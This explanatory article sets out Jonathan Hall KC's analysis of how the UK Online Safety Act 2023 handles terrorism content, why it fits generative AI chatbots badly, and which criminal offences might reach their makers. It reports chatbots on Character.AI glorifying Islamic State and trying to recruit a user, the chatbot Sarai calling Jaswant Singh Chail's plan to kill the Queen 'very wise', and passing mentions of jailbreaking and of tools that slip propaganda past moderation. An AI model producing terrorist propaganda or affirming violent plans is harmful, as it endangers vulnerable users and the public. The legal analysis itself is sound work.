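# Jonathan Hall KC on the Online Safety Act 2023 and generative AI

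## How does the Online Safety Act define terrorism content, and what did Hall say about it before chatbots?

Jonathan Hall KC is a British barrister who served as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026. The *Online Safety Act 2023*, which became law on 26 October 2023, puts safety duties on certain online services used in the UK and makes Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcing them. The material those services must deal with includes terrorism content, which the Act defines by reference to a list of criminal offences. Hall later argued that this definition fits generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) badly, because only people can commit the listed offences. He had published part of that argument in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, when the Act was still a Bill before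 Parliament and he was concerned with ordinary posts by ordinary users.

The Independent Reviewer's job is to inform public and political debate about anti-terrorism law. On his official site, under *About me*, Hall described the post as part-time and independent of government, with clearance to see secret material. Statute requires a yearly review of the main Terrorism Acts, and the reports go to Parliament. The Reviewer has an advisory role and cannot investigate individual incidents or give redress, and ministers can reject his recommendations. In his report on 2023, Hall recorded that the government had agreed to let the Home Secretary bar terrorism suspects under special restrictions from having unapproved knives, but had rejected his repeated advice on legal aid for them. He also began publishing notes on terrorism-related Bills. In *Counsel* magazine's *To review or monitor terror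 laws*, he conceded that this was not strictly reviewing legislation, but said that few parliamentarians know counter-terrorism well and that they often have to debate new powers in a hurry.

### The duties and the definition

The Act's duties on illegal content apply to user-to-user services and search services. Section 3 defines a user-to-user service as one on which users can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. This includes social media, video-sharing sites and forums. Schedule 1 exempts services whose only user content is email, SMS or MMS. Under one of the tests in section 4, the Act also covers a foreign provider if people in the UK can use its service and there are reasonable grounds to think the service's content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

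Under the Online Safety Act, providers must assess the risk of illegal content on their service and then act to reduce it. Katy Vaughan, a law lecturer at Swansea University, sets out the scheme in *The UK's Online Safety Act and 'Terrorist Content'*. The first risk assessments were due by 16 March 2025, and the safety duties applied from the next day. User-to-user services must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering illegal content, and search services must minimise the risk of it. User-to-user services must also minimise how long "priority illegal content", the most serious category, stays up, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. That category includes terrorism content and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom writes the codes of practice, which describe measures that would satisfy the duties, and the guidance on how to judge whether content is illegal.

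Section 59 of the Act defines illegal content as content that "amounts to" a relevant offence, and terrorism content as content that amounts to an offence in Schedule 5. Content amounts to an offence if using its words, images or sounds is an offence, or if possessing, viewing, accessing, publishing or disseminating it is. On a user-to-user service, only user-generated content counts. Schedule 5 lists 22 offences, with 16 from the Terrorism Act 2000, one from the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 and five from the Terrorism Act 2006. They include belonging to a banned group, fundraising, weapons training and preparing an attack. The schedule also covers attempting or conspiring to commit any of these offences, and encouraging or helping someone else to commit one. The Act therefore defines terrorism content using criminal offences, which describe things that people do.

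### "Missing Pieces"

Hall criticised that borrowing in *Missing Pieces*, a note dated 20 April 2022, about a month after the Bill reached the House of Commons. He objected first to the phrase "amounts to", because under terrorism legislation content can never amount to an offence unless somebody does something with it. The Bill tried to solve this problem by pairing content with conduct such as publishing or viewing it. Hall added in a footnote, without developing the point, that this must mean conduct by a person, "rather than a bot, which could not commit an offence".

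His main complaint was that conduct seldom completes a terrorism offence either. Most of the offences have a mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the prosecution must prove, and many allow a defence. Hall went through all 22 and tabulated what each requires beyond the conduct. Five of his entries show the variety:

| Offence | Mental element in the statute | Defence |
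|---|---|---|
| Inviting support for a banned group (2000 Act, section 12(1)) | None | None |
| Providing weapons training (2000 Act, section 54(1)) | None | Involvement wholly for a purpose other than terrorism |
| Collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist (2000 Act, section 58) | None | Reasonable excuse, including journalism and academic research |
| Encouraging terrorism (2006 Act, section 1) | Intention or recklessness | In cases of recklessness, that the person clearly did not endorse the statement |
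| Preparing terrorist acts (2006 Act, section 5) | Intention | None |

Only three of the 22 offences require no mental element and allow no defence: inviting support for a proscribed (banned) organisation, publishing an image of such an organisation's uniform, and making terrorist threats relating to radioactive devices. The true number may be lower, because Hall counted only the mental elements written into the statutes and thought it strongly arguable that some offences also contain implied ones.

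For the remaining 19, the Bill told providers to look for content that amounted to an offence but did not say how to treat the state of mind and the defences. One possible reading was that providers should assume that the required state of mind was present and that no defence applied. Hall used everyday examples to show the consequences. In one, someone teaches a shooting club member online to use a rifle, which is all the conduct that the weapons training offence requires. The instructor is innocent only because of the defence that the training has nothing to do with terrorism, so a provider that ignored defences would have to treat the lesson as terrorism content.

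In another example, the mental element is missing. Hall imagined sharing a nasheed, a popular form of music in the Islamic world, that glorifies the Taliban's victory over American and British forces in Afghanistan, because he likes the imagery and the beat. He would commit the offence of encouraging terrorism only if he intended to encourage it or knowingly risked doing so. Nobody can tell that from the song alone, and the same file could be a crime if a recruiter posted it.

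Hall suggested that the drafters may have meant providers to infer that content was illegal whenever it was realistic to suppose a guilty mind and no defence, but the Bill did not say so. An earlier draft, from May 2021, had at least included a test of whether the provider had reasonable grounds to believe that an offence was present, but that wording had been removed. He also thought "realistic" was too low a bar to protect freedom of speech. He gave the example of "I encourage my people to shoot the invaders", which could be written by a terrorist or by somebody playing a video game.

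Hall foresaw that the vagueness could lead providers to remove too little content or too much. A company that wanted to do little could say that only the three offences without a mental element or defence can be identified from the content itself, and that for every other offence the intention is uncertain or a defence may exist. A cautious company could assume terrorist intention, and almost any content could then qualify as terrorism content. Ofcom would struggle to correct either company, since regulators are wary of enforcing unclear duties.

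If the government wanted to target content, for instance so that software could search for it, Hall suggested replacing the list of offences with two definitions already in the Terrorism Act 2006, the "terrorist publication" of section 2 and the "unlawfully terrorism-related" material of section 3. In his rough summary, they cover material that people are objectively likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, and material that is likely to be useful for terrorism and that people would objectively take to be wholly or mainly for that purpose. Both depend on how an audience would understand the material, so the state of mind of the person who posted it is irrelevant. The rifle lesson would very probably fall outside these definitions, since few viewers would take it to be mainly for terrorists. The nasheed might fall within them, however innocent the person sharing it, so the clearer test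 would also catch some lawful speech.

He presented this scheme as incomplete. The Bill gave police and government specialists no way to say which material met the definitions. The existing power in section 3, under which a constable can serve a notice about unlawful content, was "clunky" and nobody had ever used it. Ministers could ban groups but not manifestos, although those of Anders Breivik and Brenton Tarrant, who carried out the massacres in Norway in 2011 and Christchurch in 2019, were highly influential. If the government's real target was conduct, Hall thought the duties needed a complete rewrite so that providers would assess the risk of users committing terrorism offences on their service, rather than the risk of users coming across content.

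### The answer in section 192

The government kept the list of offences and added the missing test for judging content. On 12 July 2022, the Commons added a new clause on how providers should make these judgements and another requiring Ofcom to issue guidance on them, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). Later that month, Hall listed the first clause among the Bill's "recent improvements" and noted that he had pointed out the original deficiencies.

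The clause became section 192 of the Act. A provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. It must base this judgement on the relevant information reasonably available to it, which depends on its size and capacity and on whether people or automated systems make the decision. For content from bots, a further subsection applies the mental element to whoever controls the bot. Ofcom's draft guidance, *Annex 10 illegal harms consultation*, notes that this threshold is lower than the criminal standard of proof. Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance* divides the test into conduct, state of mind and the absence of a defence.

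On paper this meets the central objection of "Missing Pieces". A provider may no longer assume guilt, or dismiss every case because intention is unknowable. Hall's examples now have workable answers. For the nasheed, the provider needs some ground for inferring that the user means to encourage terrorism or is reckless about it. A history of posts praising attacks might be enough, but sharing the song alone would not. For the rifle lesson, the statute requires no mental element for weapons training, so the provider has to find grounds for inferring the defence, such as the name of a club or the fact that most people who teach shooting are not training terrorists. When there is little context, the result can therefore depend on whether the law put the innocent explanation into the offence or into a defence, and a moderator would have to know which.

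### Could anyone apply it?

Hall's *Response to OFCOM consultation "Protecting people from illegal harms online"*, dated 22 January 2024, called most of the proposals on terrorism content impressive but corrected the draft guidance on the points that "Missing Pieces" had been about. The guidance left out the recklessness needed for the offence of expressing support for a banned group, and one sentence was wrong about the mental element of collecting information useful to terrorists, an offence that has none. Hall also asked Ofcom to delete a reference to the unused section 3 power, in case companies decided they could wait for a constable to do their assessments.

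Hall was blunter in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), writing that the prospect of human or technical moderators applying UK terrorism law accurately, which means inferring mental states and the absence of defences, "seems remote". He suspected that when platforms did remove terrorism content, it would be for breaking some other rule, such as a ban on violent material. Ofcom's *Volume 5 illegal harms consultation* confirms that services can remove more than the Act requires if their terms of service make this clear. But if Hall is right, the legal definition has fairly little effect on what platforms remove in practice, and whether lawful speech stays online depends on the companies' own rules.

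To show the scale of the task, Hall noted that in December 2023 TikTok had 650 French-speaking moderators for 22.7 million monthly users in France, or one for about every 35,000, and Twitter/X had 1,726 moderators for the whole world. Software would have to do much of the moderation. Hall accepted that it can quickly and accurately remove known items by matching them against a database. He thought it remained to be seen whether AI could classify new material without massive training and oversight.

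Vaughan agrees that such judgements are hard to make at scale, and cites R v Amjad, in which a court convicted a man of possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The information was a list of fitness exercises. The conviction depended on its heading, "Mujahid minimum training", and on evidence that it came from sources associated with a terrorist cause. Better classifiers would help with the heading but less with the source, which a moderator cannot identify from the text alone. Under section 192, providers judge content using only the information reasonably available to them.

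### Children and terrorism content

Hall's three responses to Ofcom's consultations dealt mostly with a different gap, the exposure of children. Police arrested 20 children for terrorism offences in 2021, then a record, and he thought it almost certain that most or all of the cases involved online behaviour. Yet he explained in his *Response to first OFCOM consultation re Online Safety Bill* (29 July 2022) that the Bill gave children no more protection from terrorism content than it gave adults, because its special duties towards children covered "content that is harmful to children", a category that excluded illegal content.

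Hall argued that children need a separate rule even though illegal content must be removed for everybody, because providers inferring whether material is illegal will reach different conclusions and some will leave it up. His example was *Siege*, a violently racist book by the neo-Nazi James Mason that was easy to find online. A company might decide that the book is a historical document and that sharing it is not a crime. Even if that is right for adults, it does not necessarily mean that a child should be able to open it. While preparing the response, Hall easily found a copy of the livestream of the terrorist attack in Buffalo, New York, on a mainstream platform, and only had to click that he was over 18.

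Hall noted in his January 2024 response that Ofcom's analysis of terrorism risk listed race, ethnicity, religion and gender as relevant characteristics of users but left out youth, which he called a blind spot. The Act requires the measures in Ofcom's codes to be "compatible with pursuit of" certain safety objectives, one of which is a higher standard of protection for children than for adults. Hall thought this phrase probably meant more than not obstructing the objectives, because it also governs basic aims such as having effective systems for managing risk, and Parliament can hardly have wanted Ofcom merely to avoid obstructing those. He concluded that the terrorism measures had to include special protection for children, and that without it Ofcom would very arguably breach its own duty. At a minimum, he wanted services to review periodically the risk of children reaching terrorism content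 and to show how they were giving priority to preventing it.

Ofcom's next consultation, in May 2024, was about protecting children. Under the heading "The Risk of Falling Between Two Stools", Hall's *Response to second OFCOM consultation re Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), dated 12 June, pointed out that much terrorism content is also hateful or violent content, which the Act's child-safety rules cover. Those categories are easier to judge than whether a post contravenes the Terrorism Acts, a task for which he did not envy providers, many of them overseas. But Ofcom's risk profiles for discussion forums and livestreaming mentioned suicide and self-harm and not hateful or violent material, despite the role of livestreamed massacres in radicalisation. A child watching one might therefore get adequate protection from neither the illegal-content rules, which made no special provision for children,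 nor the child-safety rules, which did not address this danger.

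## Why does Hall think the Act fits generative AI badly?

On 1 January 2024, about two months after the Act became law, Hall called for new laws on AI chatbots in the *Daily Telegraph*. Posing as an ordinary member of the public, he had visited Character.AI, a website where people talk to chatbots made by other users. Several of the bots he spoke to seemed designed to mimic militant and extremist groups, according to the news site kiji.is. One, described as a senior leader of Islamic State, tried to recruit him (Pearson 2024, *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*). Hall wrote that a bot "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State" (Silicon UK, *Terrorism Tsar Warns Of AI Chatbot Radicalisation Risk*). Nobody had committed a crime, because the bot was not human.

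Hall argued that it is hard to identify a person who could be legally responsible for a chatbot's statements. He called the Act "laudable" but "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI". According to Silicon UK, he reasoned that the Act fits older bots, whose scripted answers a human controls, but not generative chatbots, which compose their own. He also saw a gap in Character.AI's terms and conditions, which he read as banning human users from submitting content that promoted terrorism but not banning the site's bots from generating it. The company replied that its terms forbid hate speech and extremism, and that its products should never encourage users to harm others.

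The experiment involved only one person talking to a few bots on one website. It showed that such bots were easy to find and would promote terrorism if a user steered them towards it, but it could not show that they had radicalised anybody. Hall himself wrote in his report on 2023 that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, and that even a chatbot playing Osama bin Laden will give a recipe for lemon sponge if asked.

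The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, agreed with Hall that the law needed to change. It saw a "clear need for legislation to keep up" with online terrorist threats and said governments should urgently consider new rules, according to EU Reporter's *Laws to prevent AI terrorism are urgently needed*. The British government responded that it would do "all we can" to protect the public.

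Gareth Mott of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, was less impressed. He argued in an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism* that a determined person can usually push a chatbot into producing extremist material, and that the result is better evidence about that person than about the system. He added that people radicalised themselves with books and pamphlets before chatbots existed, and he would focus criminal law on the user. Hall and Mott agree about how the bots behave, but Mott's remedy works only if the user has broken the law, and Hall concluded that a person who only talks to a chatbot in private seldom commits a terrorism offence.

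### Who controls a chatbot?

Hall gave the full legal argument in his report on 2023, published in July 2025. He compared generative AI to a "wicked child", which can do harm but has no legal responsibility for it, so a responsible adult must be found. Section 192, in Part 11 of the Act, contains a rule for finding one. Since a bot has no mental state to infer, the provider must instead examine the actions and state of mind of whoever it can presume to be in control of the bot, or of the real controller if it knows who that is.

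Hall accepted that, on certain assumptions, this rule could make a bot's output terrorism content if its controller intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about doing so. But he objected that the Act does not define control.

The missing definition hardly matters for an older kind of bot, where somebody writes a message and sets an account to post it a thousand times. That person plainly controls the bot, and the message is good evidence of what they intended.

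On a site like Character.AI, one user creates a character, such as the Islamic State leader, the person chatting with it chooses the subject and can steer the conversation, and the company runs the model and decides what its filters block. None of them chooses the chatbot's words, and Hall stressed that nobody involved in making or using a chatbot knows precisely what it will generate.

Whose intentions the provider must examine also depends on who counts as the bot's controller. If it is the character's creator, the provider must decide whether that person was recruiting for Islamic State or making a joke, and Hall noted that the makers of such bots often present them as fun or satire. If it is the person chatting, the provider must examine the intentions of the bot's potential recruit. If it is the company, it probably wanted only to run a popular chat service, and its terms may forbid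 extremism.

The law firm Taylor Wessing sees much the same difficulty. It suggests that a provider could more convincingly attribute intent to somebody when a bot follows fixed rules than when it runs on AI and its answers are less predictable. The firm also points to section 59(12), under which the Act's references to conduct do not prevent a bot's output from amounting to an offence. This partly answers Hall's footnote in "Missing Pieces" that a bot cannot commit an offence. But Taylor Wessing reads the provision as dealing with the conduct, so it remains unclear how anyone is to find the mental element.

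One reply to Hall is that a provider does not have to prove anything to a criminal standard. Hall thought that when a chatbot posts to many users, it would be impossible to convict the person prompting it of encouraging terrorism without proof that they could predict its output. A provider does not need that proof, and recklessness is enough for the offence. If somebody builds a bot to speak as an Islamic State commander and sets it to answer strangers on a public forum, a moderator could reasonably infer that its maker knew it might encourage terrorism, even if the maker did not know which sentences it would produce. So the lack of a definition does not exempt chatbots from the Act, although it does give a reluctant company an argument for leaving their output alone.

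Ofcom might have settled the matter in its guidance, but Hall complained that the draft, like Ofcom's analysis of terrorist harm, treated bots as simple tools for posting pre-programmed content. This description does not adequately cover a chatbot that composes its own content. His report came out in July 2025, but he wrote it before Ofcom had finished the guidance and described the outcome of its consultations as awaited.

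The final version appeared on 16 December 2024. The accompanying statement, Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online Volume 3* (2024), repeated the rule about the person controlling a bot and added no test of control. It still defined a bot as software "programmed by a person to carry out a specific or predefined task". This definition suits an account that posts the same advertisement all day, but it describes the bots Hall had encountered on Character.AI poorly.

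Ofcom knew about generative chatbots by then. Five weeks earlier it had published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), after users of one platform made "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The letter dealt with which services the Act covers but did not explain whose intention counts when a chatbot writes something illegal. Hall's criticism of the draft therefore also applies to the December statement.

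### Gaps in the offences and in the duties

Hall called the Act's definition of terrorism content "parasitic on terrorism legislation", so the Act may not cover situations that the terrorism offences fail to cover. If a human recruiter posts a message inviting support for Islamic State, the recruiter commits an offence and the post is terrorism content. If a chatbot generates the same message, it may be equally persuasive, but the definition does not depend on its effect on readers. The provider has to find a person who can be said to have invited support through a bot whose words that person did not know in advance. Hall thought this would be formidably difficult to prove in court.

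Because of this dependence, Parliament could also change what the Act covers by changing the criminal law, provided that any new offence was added to the Act's list. Hall thought that legislation against terrorist chatbots could, through the Act, send a powerful signal to technology companies even if prosecutions were unlikely. Applying the Act to more companies would not have the same effect, because they would still look for content under the old definition. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, reached a similar conclusion about illegal content in general. Rei-Anderson argued that the Act might be of little help against chatbots even if it covered their providers, because its purpose is to limit the spread of content between people.

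The Act's rules on content harmful to children avoid this problem. Taylor Wessing points out that they depend on the content's effect on children, so a provider can treat a chatbot's output as if a human had written it. This resembles the audience-based test Hall suggested for terrorism content in 2022. On a service covered by those rules, a bot's praise for a massacre could count as violent or hateful content from which the provider must protect children, even if the provider could not identify anyone with the intention needed for a terrorism offence. The duties on terrorism content do not give adults equivalent protection from such praise.

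Hall's remaining objection was that the Act places duties on the providers of online services but not on programmers. He considered, for example, software that helps propagandists get past automated moderation by translating known terrorist material or altering its pixels. A platform still has to deal with the material when somebody posts it, but the Act imposes no duty on the person who wrote the software. Hall wrote that new duties for the creators of AI would be a matter for future legislation.

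How much this matters depends on how a company supplies its AI. If one company builds a model and runs a chatbot site that the Act covers, it has duties as the site's operator and can change the model to meet them. If the site uses another company's model, only the site's operator has the duties, and it may have less control over what the model generates. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home may not be using an online service at all. Extending the Act to websites that host models for download would also be difficult. Rei-Anderson doubts that a platform such as Hugging Face could effectively assess the risks of all the models it hosts.

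### What the Act already covers

Whether the Act covers a chatbot service is a separate question from whether the chatbot's output is terrorism content. Ofcom's public statements on chatbots have mostly been about coverage, while Hall's argument is mostly about the output. Three kinds of service show how far the answers can differ.

In its open letter, Ofcom stated that a site is a user-to-user service if its users can create chatbots and make them available to others. Character.AI is such a site. Ofcom added that any text, images or videos these chatbots create are user-generated content, which the Act regulates. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because section 55 limits user-generated content to material that another user of the service may encounter, and a chatbot's reply in a private conversation would normally reach only the person who prompted it.

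The disagreement is about whose content the bot's replies are. Taylor Wessing explains that, under section 55, user-generated content includes content from an automated tool "applied by the user". If the person who created the Islamic State bot was applying the tool, Hall was another user encountering that person's content, and Ofcom's reading works. If Hall was applying it himself by typing prompts, no other user could encounter the replies, and Rei-Anderson's doubt is justified. The wording allows either reading. The bot's public name and description are easier to classify, because its creator wrote them and anyone browsing the site could see them.

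Even if Ofcom is right that the duties can apply to the replies, the company must still infer that somebody has committed an offence before treating the replies as terrorism content. In doing so, it faces all the uncertainty about control that Hall described.

The Act covers social networks whether or not bots post on them, so the doubts about bots on these networks concern their posts. Many cases are simple. Hall thought that if somebody asks a chatbot to write propaganda, reads the result and posts it, the existing offences apply as they would with any other editing software, because the person knows the content before publishing it. Ofcom likewise regulates AI-generated posts exactly as it does human ones.

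The harder case is a chatbot that a user sets up to reply to strangers without checking each message. Its posts are still user-generated content, because the user has applied an automated tool. Taylor Wessing thinks this would include a bot hired from another company, since section 55 depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it. But when a provider decides whether a post is illegal, section 192 depends on who controls the tool, so the relevant person could differ between the two sections.

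The prompt can sometimes resolve the difficulty. Hall imagined somebody telling a chatbot that they love Hamas and want a picture of its flag to show their online friends. If that person can be considered responsible for publishing the picture, the request could give grounds to suspect that they support a banned group, as the offence of displaying such a group's symbols requires. A moderator who sees only the flag on a social network does not have that evidence.

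The Act's duties may not cover chatbots that the network operates. A user-to-user service has to act only on user-generated content, and Taylor Wessing concludes that posts from an account controlled by the provider do not count as user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. The company would thus have to remove a terrorist message from a user's bot, but not the same message from its own bot unless a user shared it.

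Ofcom explained in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with it and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornography. The provider of such a chatbot has no duties under the Act concerning terrorism content, so Hall's questions about control and intention do not arise. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

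These limits had consequences in February 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse. Rei-Anderson recounts that Ofcom continued to investigate the social network X but decided not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok app, over the illegal images. Ofcom did continue to examine whether xAI's age checks were good enough. The government then announced that it would seek powers to bring chatbots clearly within the Act.

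Many well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, fail at least one of Ofcom's conditions because they can search the web. That does not make everything they generate subject to the duties on terrorism content. A chatbot that can produce pornography has to check its users' ages, but this requirement does not concern terrorism. One that searches the web is a search service, and Rei-Anderson argues that its duties on illegal content cover only material it finds by searching. They may not cover even that material, since the Act refers to search requests "made by the user" and a chatbot may run a search without the user requesting one.

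Taylor Wessing interprets the search rules more broadly, defining search results as whatever the search engine presents in response to a request, not only copies of other people's pages. A chatbot's own summary of a terrorist manifesto could therefore fall under the search duties on this reading but not on Rei-Anderson's. The provider would still have to work out whether the summary amounted to an offence.

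### Companies' own rules

Hall still wrote that, in principle, the Act's safety standards and companies' terms and conditions should together reduce the scale of AI-made terrorism content. This is most plausible for propaganda that a person makes with AI and then posts, because the Act treats it like any other post and Hall expected most mass-produced propaganda to come from ordinary AI tools.

A company can also avoid the problem of control by enforcing its own rules. If it bans praise of terrorist groups on every account, its moderators can apply the ban without asking who was behind a bot or what they intended. Ofcom thought many services would probably rely on their own terms, alone or alongside judgements about illegality, and in its final guidance it accepts this as a way of meeting the duty to take down illegal content.

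The Act only requires a company's terms of service to cover illegal content. If a chatbot's message is not terrorism content because nobody had the necessary intention, the company may ban or allow it. Hall believed he had found this gap in Character.AI's terms in January 2024. In his later report, he thought it too early to say how platforms would weigh the costs of complying with the Act against the risks of ignoring it, or whether terrorism content would move to private messages, encrypted services and the dark web.

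## Where does Hall think platform duties should end and criminal law begin?

Hall would reserve criminal law for people who deliberately build, adapt or share AI for a harmful purpose. He thought that a company making a general-purpose model is too far removed from any attack to be liable for terrorism, even if some users ask the model for propaganda. Websites offering such models for download might have online safety duties instead. He set out these views in the generative AI annex to his report on 2023. The annex considers everyone who contributes to a chatbot's output, from the firm supplying the computing power to the person typing the prompt.

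The annex is a search for the responsible adult behind the "wicked child". If a child is too young to be guilty of a crime, one can still ask who brought it up, taught it and fed it. Hall asked the equivalent questions about a model and found that many people contribute to it. He sorted their conduct roughly as follows:

| Conduct | Hall's view |
|---|---|
| Supplying computing power, data centres or payment systems | Far too remote to punish |
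| Supplying the huge datasets behind general-purpose models | Too remote |
| Supplying a tailored dataset that equips a model to generate terrorism content | Might justify prosecution |
| Making a general-purpose model without enough safeguards | Too remote, as with the makers of knives |
| Training a model or creating a chatbot to generate terrorism content | Might justify prosecution |
| Removing a model's safeguards ("jailbreaking") | Too remote, unless the aim is to enable terrorism content |
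| Joining a crowd of users who corrupt a model that learns from them | Blame too diffuse without proof of a plan |
| Making a plug-in intended to turn a harmless model into a source of terrorism content | Might justify prosecution |
| Hosting or advertising a general-purpose model | Too remote for terrorism liability, but online safety duties might apply |
| Sharing a model specially designed to generate terrorism content | Liability needs considering |

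Hall draws the line between platform duties and criminal law mainly according to a person's purpose. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model because they dislike censorship may do the same technical work as someone who does it to help propagandists, but only the second person might deserve prosecution. The crowd in the table refers to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users bombarded it with offensive ideas until it produced racist and antisemitic messages.

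### Why Hall would not prosecute AI companies

Hall did not think people should be criminally liable for harm only distantly caused by what they did. His example was the 2017 terrorist murder at Finsbury Park Mosque. The killer, Darren Osborne, had become obsessed with a BBC documentary on grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable and had no legal duty to consider that a viewer might react like this. Hall added that although people generate a great deal of harmful content online, little terrorism results from it, so much of the worst AI-generated content may have no bad effect.

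The BBC comparison is weaker for a company that knows its model is generating terrorist propaganda and does nothing. Hall considered whether such a company might already have a duty to act. In R v Miller, a case about a fire started by a dropped cigarette, the courts recognised a duty to counteract a danger one has created. But no court had applied that duty to someone who helped others produce speech, for example by selling word-processing software, and Hall thought it "highly doubtful" that the creator of an AI model has such a duty.

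Hall did not want terrorism law to create that duty either. A terrorism conviction can bring stricter rules on release from prison and years of reporting personal details to the police, and he thought the terrorist label should go only to people who deserve it. He thought it must be rare for somebody to be a terrorist through omission. One exception is the offence of failing to tell the police about an imminent attack. It did not seem to him that failing to stop a model from generating terrorism content belonged in the same category.

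Hall also saw free expression as a reason for restraint. He accepted that AI-generated text may have less intrinsic value than a person's own words, but pointed out that it can help people with poor literacy deal with officials, or give them information they could not otherwise read. A broad offence might also frighten developers away from Britain while doing little about those abroad.

Hall discussed alternatives to prosecution such as licensing, independent audits, transparency reports and civil liability. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, moves much of the responsibility for self-driving cars from the driver to the companies providing the system. But Hall warned that the internet is not highly regulated and that online companies have less financial incentive than car makers to meet safety standards. Given his objections to prosecution, regulators would still have a good deal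 to do.

### Private conversations with chatbots

Hall uses the term "documentary offences" for terrorism offences that people commit by publishing or displaying words or images. They include encouraging terrorism, spreading terrorist publications and inviting support for a banned group. He considered how they apply to a private conversation with a chatbot and to a bot whose posts many people can see.

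Hall called a user's private conversation with a chatbot a "closed loop" because its content reaches no other person. He concluded that the user cannot commit a documentary offence in a closed loop, however inflammatory the prompts. Encouraging a chatbot to commit terrorism is not a crime, since a chatbot cannot commit crimes. The user becomes liable only when they start preparing an attack or obtain instructions useful to a terrorist.

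The case of Jaswant Singh Chail made this a practical concern. Chail, who had poor mental health, took a crossbow to the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the late Queen. He had been talking to a chatbot called Sarai. When he told it he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise" and said it knew he was very well trained. In October 2023, the Central Criminal Court sentenced him to nine years in prison for treason.

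Hall used the case of Sarai, a virtual girlfriend, to explain how a closed loop with nobody to contradict them might radicalise somebody who is lonely, unhappy and already looking for extreme answers. A chatbot responds patiently and agreeably at any hour, and talking to it can feel like talking to a friend. But Sarai had not been designed to recruit terrorists, and Hall stressed that, when he wrote, this was the only case he knew of anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack.

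Chail's case is therefore better evidence of the danger than of a need for new terrorism offences. The courts could already punish him, and a law against purpose-built terrorist chatbots would not have applied to the makers of Sarai. The exchange also does not show that the chatbot gave him the idea, since he announced his purpose himself.

### Bots that post in public, and the people who make them

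A bot that comments on other people's posts on a platform such as Telegram does have a human audience. The user's liability is still doubtful because, as Hall said when discussing control, whoever prompts the bot does not know precisely what it will write. Prompting a bot is an example of what Hall called "end-user conduct", meaning what the last person to interact with the AI does. He called everyone else's part in making, training or distributing the AI "upstream conduct", and he found the law on this even weaker.

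Someone who trains a chatbot does not appear to be the publisher of what it later writes, so the offence of encouraging terrorism is unlikely to apply. The offence of spreading terrorist publications can cover a service that gives people access to them, but Hall read it as covering only publications that already exist. The offence of preparing terrorist acts does not apply, because spreading propaganda is not an act of terrorism. He advised against extending that offence to preparations for encouraging terrorism, because sharpening a pencil to write a placard could then be a crime.

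The Serious Crime Act 2007 looks more promising. It punishes people who do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, if they intend to help or, for some crimes, believe that somebody will commit the crime and that their act will help. The crime itself does not have to take place. Somebody who gave an acquaintance a chatbot, intending to help him generate bomb instructions, could be guilty even if the acquaintance never used it.

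But a helper is liable only if the act they help with would be a crime, and a user in a closed loop with a chatbot commits none. On Hall's analysis, a person could therefore build and release a chatbot specifically to radicalise lonely people without committing an offence of encouraging or assisting terrorism.

If a bot posts in public, there is potentially a crime that someone could have assisted, but the 2007 Act mostly covers direct help. Someone who helped indirectly is liable only if they arranged for another person to give direct help, and a programmer who trains a model that a stranger later puts online has not done that. The prosecution would also have to prove that the programmer intended the bot to generate the narrow range of propaganda that is illegal, which Hall thought "insuperably difficult". Proving that the programmer believed it would do so would not be enough for encouraging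 terrorism or spreading terrorist publications, because Parliament excluded both crimes from the part of the Act that allows conviction on belief. Hall called the Act "seriously unwieldy" and saw a strong case for replacing it with something simpler.

### Planning an attack with AI

The law is much stronger when someone uses AI to plan violence. A person who asks a chatbot for help while intending to commit an attack is already preparing a terrorist act, and the computer becomes an article held for a terrorist purpose. Even without that intention, obtaining information that is by its nature useful to a terrorist, such as advice on carrying out a vehicle attack, can be an offence.

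A developer who creates a model to help others plan attacks also commits the preparation offence, which covers assisting other people's terrorism. Hall thought that a model specially adapted to give attack instructions could itself count as information useful to a terrorist, even though a user would have to question it to get the instructions. He compared it to an electronic key that unlocks a useful document, which the law already covers.

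The criminal law leaves some gaps. Most people use models online and do not hold a copy, so it may be hard to prove that they possessed one. A person who uses an ordinary chatbot to train himself has probably not received terrorist training in the legal sense, because no other person provided it. These gaps matter less because anyone who intends an attack is guilty of the preparation offence anyway. The serious gap in Hall's analysis concerns persuasion. If a purpose-built chatbot talks somebody into a plot, that person becomes liable once they start preparing it, but the chatbot's maker may not be liable for the persuasion.

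### A new offence for the makers of terrorist chatbots

Hall proposes a tool-type offence, which punishes people for making or supplying an article designed for crime, whether or not anyone has used it. His model is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers hacking tools. Under that section, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool intending that somebody use it for hacking, or to supply one believing that somebody is likely to. It is also an offence to obtain one in order to use it or pass it on. Prosecutors do not need to find a hacker who used the tool, so a similar law for chatbots would avoid the main weakness of the Serious Crime Act.

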